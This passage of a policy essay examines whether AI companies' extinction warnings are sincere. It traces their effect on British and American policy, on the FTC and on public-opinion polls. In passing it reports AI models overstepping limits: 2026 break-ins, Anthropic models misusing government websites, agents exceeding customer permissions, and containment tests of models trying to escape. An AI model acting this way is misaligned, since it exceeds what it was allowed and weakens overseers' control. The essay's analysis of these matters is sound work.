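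### What nobody can score in advance

All of these successful predictions were about AI's capabilities, so they give only limited support to the most frightening warnings, which are about what AI will do to humanity. Someone who correctly predicted that AI would write excellent code by 2026 may know a lot about how quickly models improve. To be right about extinction, they must also be right that such models will have dangerous goals, that nobody will notice in time and that people will fail to stop them, and no forecaster has a track record on those questions.

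A forecast of extinction is also unusual because nobody could confirm it. In *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* (Techdirt, 2023), Nirit Weiss-Blatt asked whether the people predicting an AI apocalypse would admit they were wrong if it didn't happen. One reader asked whether she would admit she was wrong if it did, and another replied that she wouldn't, because everyone would be dead by then.

Humanity's survival can count against such a forecast, but how much depends on the probability the forecaster gave. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, close to Hubinger's figure, another gives zero, and an observer in 2026 thinks the two are equally likely to be right. If humanity has survived to 2036, the observer should lower the first forecaster's chance of being right only slightly, from 50% to about 47%. If the first forecaster had said 95%, that chance would fall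 to about 5%.

Dismissals of extinction risk are also hard to test. When the 2023 statement came out, the retired nuclear scientist Cheryl Rofer called its central claim "BS", according to Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023). AI has not caused human extinction since then, which is consistent with her view but also with a real risk that has not yet led to catastrophe.

### Crying wolf

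Jones compares warnings about AI to Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy who shouts about a wolf so often that nobody comes when a real one appears. Technology executives have announced one danger after another, he writes, and "None of that has come to pass." He says the public no longer knows what to believe. He still considers the risk of rogue AI building biological weapons or attacking infrastructure serious, and he argues that constant exaggeration makes people ignore such risks.

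It is reasonable to trust the companies less when their earlier warnings came to nothing, and GPT-2 is a fair example. But many people also conclude that the present warning will come to nothing, which assumes that the danger is about the same every year. If the danger grows as AI becomes more capable, we should expect little harm so far whether or not the warnings are right.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. If "dangerous" means a 10% risk of catastrophe every year, the chance of seven years without a catastrophe is 48%, and after seven such years that person should lower their estimate from 10% to about 5%. If "dangerous" instead means a risk of one in 100,000 in the first year that triples every year after, the chance of seven years without a catastrophe is about 99%, and the estimate should fall only to 9.9%. Yet under this second definition,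 the next three years together carry a risk of about 27%.

Most extinction warnings are like the second case because they concern systems more capable than today's. The boy who cried wolf claimed that a wolf was already there, so the villagers could check.

This reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone can explain away a failed prediction by saying that the danger is still growing. People who rely on it should say which smaller accidents they expect first. The loss-of-control argument implies that as models improve, they should more often get around restrictions that stand between them and a goal. The break-ins of summer 2026 and the cases Anthropic disclosed that October fit this better than they fit LeCun's view that a machine will have no such drives unless somebody programs them in. But they don't show how fast the risk is growing. To measure that, METR or a government institute would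 have to run the same containment tests on every new generation of models and publish how often each one tries to get out.

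## What each reading has done to policy

Britain and the United States already have government institutes that could run such containment tests, largely because officials in 2023 took the companies' warnings as sincere. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in May 2023, six days before the extinction statement came out. About a week after the statement, he announced that Britain would host an AI safety summit.

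The warnings also changed how Britain spent money it had already promised. In April the government had announced £100 million for a taskforce to help the country build and use its own large AI models. In June Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth to run it. Hogarth was an investor who had just published an essay calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". He shifted the taskforce's focus to testing models for dangers, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute, the first of its kind.

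The summit took place that month at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Several companies agreed to let governments test their models before release, but *Politico* reported the following April that most had not let the British institute do so. More than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals called the summit a missed opportunity because it left out people whom AI was already harming. Kamala Harris, then the U.S. vice president, announced an American institute the same week and argued in London that when a faulty algorithm makes an old man lose his health coverage, the threat is existential for him.

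Sunak believed the warnings but didn't trust the companies to deal with the risks. He said governments shouldn't rely on AI developers "marking their own homework". He also said Britain would not rush to regulate, so its institute got money and experts but no power to stop a release. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. Both kept testing models for dangerous abilities.

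### California's SB 1047

The first big American fight over turning the warnings into binding law was in California. Scott Wiener, a state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, with support from the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

The bill would have required developers of these models to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. It would also have protected employees who reported dangers and let the state's attorney general sue developers.

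OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's investment firm opposed the bill. OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes and got several of them, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. Musk, Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, as did more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies, including companies that were lobbying against it.

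Opponents of the bill repeated both main accusations against the warnings. LeCun said the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk that a few "delusional" think tanks were spreading. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley, complained that it concentrated on hypothetical dangers and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as deepfakes and discrimination.

Others called the bill regulatory capture. Investors said it would crush start-ups and open-source developers and leave AI to the largest companies. This was hard to believe, since three of those companies were fighting the bill and its $100 million threshold spared almost every start-up. Critics had a better case against Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety and had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sold AI safety testing and might have profited from the audits in the bill. Hendrycks gave up his shares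 in July. His conflict of interest was a good reason to read the audit clause carefully, but giving up the shares did not change the clause's merits.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that it judged models by their size. He argued that a small model helping run a power grid could be more dangerous than a huge one answering customers' questions, so a law covering only the largest models might give the public a "false sense of security". He did not say the danger was invented, and he wrote that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

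Twelve days earlier, though, he had told a technology conference that he had to distinguish demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones and that he worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers. The charges of hype and capture therefore probably had some influence on him. But a governor who feared losing the state's most valuable industry might have vetoed the bill even if he had never heard either charge.

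The concealment charge had a clearer effect on later legislation. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report drew lessons from the secrecy of tobacco and oil companies. It recommended more disclosure, outside checks and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, to follow the report, and Newsom signed it that September. SB 53 requires safety plans and incident reports and protects employees who speak up, but it doesn't forbid companies from releasing dangerous models.

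### Vance, Cruz and the fight over state laws

At the Paris summit in February 2025, JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He added that when a huge established company asks for safety rules, officials should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

That is a good question to ask about any particular rule, but Vance used it to justify a decision Trump had already made when he revoked Biden's order on AI safety three weeks earlier. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable.

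Republicans in Congress next tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, rewrote the ban so that states would lose federal broadband money if they ignored it. The ban's supporters argued mainly that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China.

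The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and even Cruz voted for removal. Opponents had talked mostly about children's safety, musicians' rights to their own voices and the powers of the states. Whether AI executives were sincere about extinction seems to have made little difference to the vote, and concern about present harms seems to have mattered more.

Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

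### The White House after September 2026

Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*). He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), he also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

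Trump's question is awkward for his own advisers. Sacks says the companies want rules as protection from competitors. If the rules would bankrupt the companies instead, the advisers need another explanation for why the companies are asking for them.

The administration had already treated one danger as real. In June it used export-control law to ban two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks, because officials feared people could get around the safeguards against hacking. Garekar notes that the administration had to use export controls because no law dealt with AI safety. The same month, Trump signed an order that let companies decide whether the government would review their new models.

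The government called the September warnings a hoax, but became much more active after them. On 29 September the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. Walker (2026) wrote that the accord's rules resembled what the companies were already doing (*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. When Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government websites, the task force told the whole industry to report such incidents immediately.

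In December the task force and six companies agreed on deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), by 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance. The promises are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

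It is hard to say how much of this the warnings caused, because accidents were coming to light at the same time. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) links the administration's tougher approach to the accidents. The June ban supports that link, since it came before Coxon resigned and responded to a specific weakness in particular models. The hoax charge gave Trump a reason to refuse a new law, but it didn't stop his officials from intervening.

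### Three bills in Congress

Congress was already working on AI before Coxon resigned, but slowly. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). After the warnings, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). John Kennedy, another Republican, planned a bill to require a "kill switch", and Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for voting on any of them.

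By early December there were three more detailed proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
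| Who would test models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | The government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release |

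The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

The September warnings seem to have affected what these bills contain. Amodei had asked for limits on the pace of AI development, which no earlier bill dealt with directly. The FRONTIER Act also changed. In July its sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), but none of the December bills would override stronger state laws. The midterm elections and the summer's break-ins probably contributed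 to these changes too.

Someone could support all three bills without trusting Amodei. The sponsors take the danger seriously enough to let officials block a model, but they want somebody other than the developer to test it. None of the bills is law, and Trump could veto any of them.

### The Federal Trade Commission and safety claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without a new law because it already enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices that dates from 1938. On 30 September 2026 a spokesperson confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called this the first major American regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI and the warnings about existential risk. But the warnings didn't start the investigation, which according to Walker was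 under way before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July.

On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi reports that the agency planned to make executives testify, and that it asked for marketing materials and documents about security incidents and safeguards. Investigators could use these to compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew at the time.

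Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to mislead. It also expects a company to have reasonable evidence for a factual claim before making it. In 2024, for example, it accused Evolv, which sold AI scanners to schools, of overstating how well the scanners detected weapons. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

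The FTC could treat AI safety statements the same way. Suppose a company advertises that its agents never exceed the permissions a customer gives them, but its logs from the previous month show three agents exceeding them. The claim would matter to business customers and the logs contradict it, so the company would be exposed to FTC action even if its chief executive had never heard of the logs.

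The same test applies to exaggerated claims about what a product can do. If a company advertises that its model finds thousands of serious security flaws, the FTC can ask for the evidence. A warning that AI might kill everyone within ten years is much harder to challenge, since it is an opinion about the future and few people subscribe to a chatbot because of it. American free-speech law also protects such warnings far more strongly than advertisements when executives make them in essays asking for new laws. The FTC is therefore better equipped to catch a company that hides its accidents than one that exaggerates the risk of catastrophe.

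Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, seems to suspect the companies of both. Walker reports that Ferguson thinks they are trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" to keep out smaller competitors. Ferguson's independence is open to question because he is also a vice chair of the White House task force that negotiated the voluntary deadlines.

Subpoenas are a way of gathering evidence and don't show that a company broke the law. Even if the FTC finds deception, it usually can't fine a company for a first offense. It can order the company to stop and seek fines if the company disobeys. States may get to court before the FTC does. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

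### Opposite policies from the same distrust

People who agree that AI companies are dishonest can still want opposite laws. Trump thinks the danger is a hoax and concludes that the country doesn't need new rules. Blumenthal thinks OpenAI may be hiding how bad its accidents were and wants mandatory outside audits.

Dishonest warnings from AI companies are a weak argument for having no rules, because an untrustworthy warning is not evidence of safety. *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that Sacks told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" and that developers are responsible for making their technology safe. It is odd to accuse a company of deceiving the country about a danger and then leave the company to manage that danger. Sacks argues that lawsuits and market pressure will discipline the company, which doesn't depend on anyone believing what it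 says.

People who take the danger seriously also disagree about what governments should do. Sunak took the companies' warnings seriously and relied on voluntary testing, while Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the companies altogether.

### Policies that do not depend on sincerity

A law depends on a company's sincerity only where officials have to take the company's word for something. The White House accord depends heavily on sincerity, because the companies made voluntary promises and will hire their own auditors. If public officials choose the tests and pay the testers, it matters much less whether Amodei means what he says.

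Voluntary testing can still work. In September, OpenAI stopped the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in safety tests. But a company that decides for itself which results are bad enough to stop a release can also loosen that standard when a competitor gets ahead.

Independent testing is worth paying for even if the danger is fairly unlikely. Suppose that testing every frontier model costs $200 million a year and halves the chance of a $100 billion AI disaster. The testing would pay for itself if the chance of such a disaster without it were above 0.4% a year. If testing also delayed useful products, costing another $800 million a year, the threshold would rise to 2%. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave most of the risks they considered at least a 10% chance over five years, which is roughly 2% a year. A skeptic who puts the chance much lower could reasonably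 oppose the tests, but the calculation doesn't depend on the companies' motives.

Rules for reporting accidents also make sense whether the warnings are sincere or hype, provided that companies don't benefit from hiding accidents. Suppose disclosing an accident costs a company $10 million in penalties and lost business, and the company thinks outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering it anyway. The company can expect to save money by keeping quiet unless getting caught costs more than about $33 million. Officials should therefore punish concealment much more heavily than the accident itself. Protecting whistleblowers makes discovery more likely and places little burden on honest companies.

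Liability for actual damage is another measure that both sides can accept. Constantin reports that from 9 December the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person won't have to prove that the developer was careless. Courts will also be able to presume that a product was defective if its maker refuses to hand over relevant evidence, which discourages concealment. But the rules compensate people rather than companies, so they would not help a business in Hugging Face's position.

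Other proposals are much harder to justify without good evidence that the danger is real. They include speed limits on AI research, licenses for new models, and permission for competitors to slow down together. If the danger is small, these measures would delay useful products and might protect the leading companies, with little gain in safety. If the danger is large, they may be justified even if every executive who asked for them was insincere.

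Officials should therefore have good test results before they use the stronger powers, but the SAFE AI Act could give them the powers first. Hashim and colleagues point out that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill passed, while most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. In the meantime, the secretary might have to rely on what a developer said about its own model when deciding whether to halt it.

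## What each reading has done to public trust

Most Americans seem to think AI could be catastrophic, and most also distrust the executives who say so, according to polls taken in the three weeks after Coxon's resignation.

*Politico*'s poll included the most direct question about whether the warnings are sincere. The London firm Public First conducted it online with 2,064 U.S. adults from 13 to 15 September 2026. About half said that AI leaders who warn the technology could kill humanity believe it, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Another 26% called such statements marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Fear of AI also crossed party lines. Among people who voted in 2024, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, although Trump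 calls such talk a hoax. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that the people who thought destruction "almost certain" were evenly split between Harris and Trump voters.

Two weeks later, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%).

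The Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, reports that about eight in ten adults told the same pollsters that the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

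The table paraphrases the questions but keeps the pollsters' answer options.

| Question | Poll | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | *Politico*, 13–15 September, as The Express Tribune and Landymore report it | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small or none 22% |
| How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
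| How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, not at all 45% |
| Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows AI down? | Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| How fast is AI developing? | AP-NORC, 24–28 September, as Fortune reports it | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

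The results of polls like these depend heavily on which answers they offer. *Politico* asked people to choose between pausing AI development, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing it for its benefits. 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Many of the people who chose a pause in *Politico*'s poll would probably have accepted a slowdown if the poll had offered one.

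### Believing the warning and distrusting the speaker

Quinnipiac asked the same people about survival and about trust. If 73% are concerned about survival and 74% have little or no trust, then between 47% and 73% of Americans hold both views.

Most of this distrust can't come from the belief that the warnings are hype, because only 26% of *Politico*'s respondents held that view. Even if all of them distrusted AI leaders, nearly half the population would still distrust those leaders for some other reason. The comparison is rough because it combines two polls with different samples, but the gap is far too large for sampling error to explain.

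One likely reason is that people believe the warnings and think less of the companies for building AI anyway. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a similar problem. An executive who says that AI could become vastly more powerful leads people to ask why the company is racing to build it, and one who warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars sounds like either a hypocrite or a salesman.

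The companies would need to respond differently to each kind of distrust. Proof that Amodei was really afraid might increase trust among people who think the warnings are marketing, but it would reduce trust among people who think he is reckless, because it would show that he knew the danger and went ahead. When Hubinger confirmed that he and his colleagues believe AI could kill everyone, he answered the charge of hype but strengthened the charge of recklessness.

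The two answers that news reports describe for *Politico*'s question about sincerity also leave out some views. Serazio thinks a warning can be both honest and good for sales, and Blumenthal suspects OpenAI of hiding something worse than it admits. About a quarter of respondents chose neither answer, though some of them may have done so because they didn't know.

Distrust of AI executives has not led most people to dismiss the danger. The 86% who support independent safety standards include many who distrust the executives, and they seem to want somebody else to check the companies' work, though it is less clear whom they would accept. Labow reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more and 39% trust neither to do a good job. Independent standards may be so popular partly because supporting them doesn't require choosing a particular regulator.

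### What else could have lowered trust

None of this shows that the warnings caused the distrust, since opinion of AI had worsened well before September. In April 2025, 44% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. By March 2026 the figure was 55%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,397 adults. At the end of September, after three weeks of headlines about extinction, the figure was 53%.

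Opinion about the speed of AI looks just as steady. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% held this view in February, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% seven months later. The two results aren't quite comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure. Among those with an opinion, the share was 75%. Either way, there is no sign that the September warnings convinced many more people that AI was moving too fast.

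Suspicion of the companies' motives is older too. In mid-May, CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults. In that poll, 78% said AI companies were promoting AI to give themselves more power, and the same share said they were doing so to replace workers.

So the September warnings probably didn't create the distrust. But executives had been issuing warnings since 2023, and steady numbers in one autumn can't rule out an effect from earlier years. Opinion about jobs shows how hard it is to separate the causes. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Amodei made his forecast about entry-level office jobs in May 2025, near the start of that period, so some of the fear about jobs may have come from an AI executive's warning, though not from one about extinction.

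Many people evidently turned against data centers without changing their minds about AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 1,241 people who answered two surveys about four months apart. Opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance. Opponents' reasons were mostly practical. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of opponents chose electricity costs from a list of three reasons, 64% chose water and 41% chose noise.

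Josh Marshall, who founded the political site Talking Points Memo, drew the same distinction after reading *Politico*'s results. In the site's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, he calls fear of extinction and anger at data centers "two distinct channels of opposition". The Annenberg figures support him, although they predate Coxon's resignation and the surveys didn't ask about trust in the companies.

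Party loyalty seems to affect trust as well. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, while the overall figure stayed at about 46%. Democrats and Republicans had seen the same large changes in the technology, so a likelier cause of the reversal is that a Republican president had taken office and become AI's most prominent promoter.

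Distrust may also carry over from social media, since Google and Meta are in both businesses. In the Annenberg surveys, people rated AI worst for its effects on privacy, children's safety online and jobs, and the first two have been common complaints about social media for years. This explanation is plausible, but those ratings don't test it. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled most among young adults, who had become more skeptical about AI's overall impact, its effect on jobs and how businesses use it, but that pattern would fit almost any of these causes.

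It is also impossible to say how much fear of extinction has grown, because the pollsters used different words, offered different answers and questioned different groups. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* describes a survey, apparently from November 2025, in which 53% thought this somewhat or very likely. About half a year later, only 27% of voters in another poll thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. *Politico*'s figure, which came later still, was 63%, but "a moderate risk" is much easier to agree to than "likely".

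### Experiments on who gives the warning

An experiment could separate these causes far better than a poll. No published experiment seems to have given people the same warning about AI from different sources, such as a company, a professor or a former employee, or shown only some of them the accusation of hype. Hoes and Gilardi varied what people read about AI's dangers but not the source of the warning.

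The closest available evidence comes from a study of warning labels on false news. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2024) showed 2,049 people information with warning labels from the social media platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI system. All four kinds of label made people trust false information less, and the AI label worked slightly better than the rest. It worked significantly better than the others among people who distrusted news organizations, while the source made no difference among people who trusted them.

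If this applies to warnings about AI, even a distrusted chief executive can frighten people, and the choice of speaker matters most for audiences who already distrust the usual authorities. It may not apply, because a label on a news story is a small thing and the labeler in Horne's experiment wasn't selling the story.

Another experiment, reported in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), tested how warnings affect trust in language models among people who use them to look for health information. The 384 participants who saw structured information about the risks rated their trust in the models at 2.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.13 among the 116 who saw none. Seeing the information did not make participants significantly more confident about when to rely on the models. The drop in trust counts only slightly against the theory that warnings are advertising, because a warning that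 a chatbot may get a medical answer wrong doesn't make the chatbot sound powerful.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could write one warning about losing control of AI and attribute it at random to a chief executive, a university scientist or an employee who had just resigned. Half the readers in each group would also read a short argument that such warnings are marketing. All readers would say how likely they thought a catastrophe was, how much they trusted the speaker and which laws they supported. Detecting a difference of five percentage points between any two of the six versions would take about 1,600 people per version. The total would be nearly 10,000, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

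The most interesting result would be how the accusation of hype affects belief in the danger. If it lowered only trust in the executive, readers would be separating the speaker's motives from the truth of the claim. If it also made people who had heard the warning from the scientist less worried, accusing companies of hype would be discrediting people who have nothing to sell.

### An evening at Harvard

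*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares an audience's views before and after hearing a warning from outside the industry. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions at the end.

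The organizers adapted their question about extinction from Grace's survey, but told people to assume that companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third of them raised their estimate, 7% lowered it and the rest didn't change it. The 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject were the most likely to change their estimates, with 60% raising them and nobody lowering them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, nobody raised their estimate and two lowered it.

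The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey and 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Some may have felt pressure to report more worry after listening to Soares, who is one of the study's two authors. The study had no comparison group that heard a different speaker or no talk at all, and nobody measured whether the change lasted beyond that evening.

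The study suggests that people who are new to the argument and willing to listen can find it persuasive when the speaker doesn't run an AI company. It can't show whether the same talk from Amodei would have persuaded them less. The questionnaire also had no question about whether people trusted Soares, who had a book to sell.

### Fear without urgency

People can tell a pollster that AI may kill everyone without having to act on it, just as they can sign the extinction statement without having to act on it. How voters rank issues by importance is a better guide to how strongly they feel.

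Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Overall, 25% of voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI as a top issue.

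By subtraction, only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and named AI. Roughly one in fourteen voters who expected extinction named AI, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. These fractions are rough because the published figures are rounded, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made hardly any difference to how highly voters ranked AI.

The poll came before Coxon's resignation, and the share who put AI near the top may have risen since. AP-NORC asked in September which goals the government should prioritize in its approach to AI, not whether AI mattered more than rent or health care, so its results don't show whether that share has changed. Jain thinks opinion could move quickly once the danger stops being theoretical. He compares AI with abortion, where polls gave little hint of how badly Republicans would suffer in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned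 *Roe v. Wade*.

Given this indifference, *From catastrophic to concrete* recommends campaigning on everyday concerns to raise AI's political importance and create demand for rules. The paper, which the Centre for Future Generations wrote with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests that this is because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge the speed of exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives.

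Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, fits that account well. He told the Associated Press that he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, but said of AI's future, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

However, voters would have another reason to distrust people who warn about AI if they found out that campaigners were following this advice. A campaigner who mainly fears extinction but talks only about children and jobs is choosing words for their effect and hiding their main concern. Coxon accused AI executives of something similar when he said they tone down their fears to sound sensible.

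The events of September 2026 also complicate the finding that existential risk mobilizes people least, because Coxon's warning led senators to promise bills within days. But attention in Washington doesn't necessarily mean the issue will sway voters. As the midterm elections approached, Fortune described data centers as prominent in major races.
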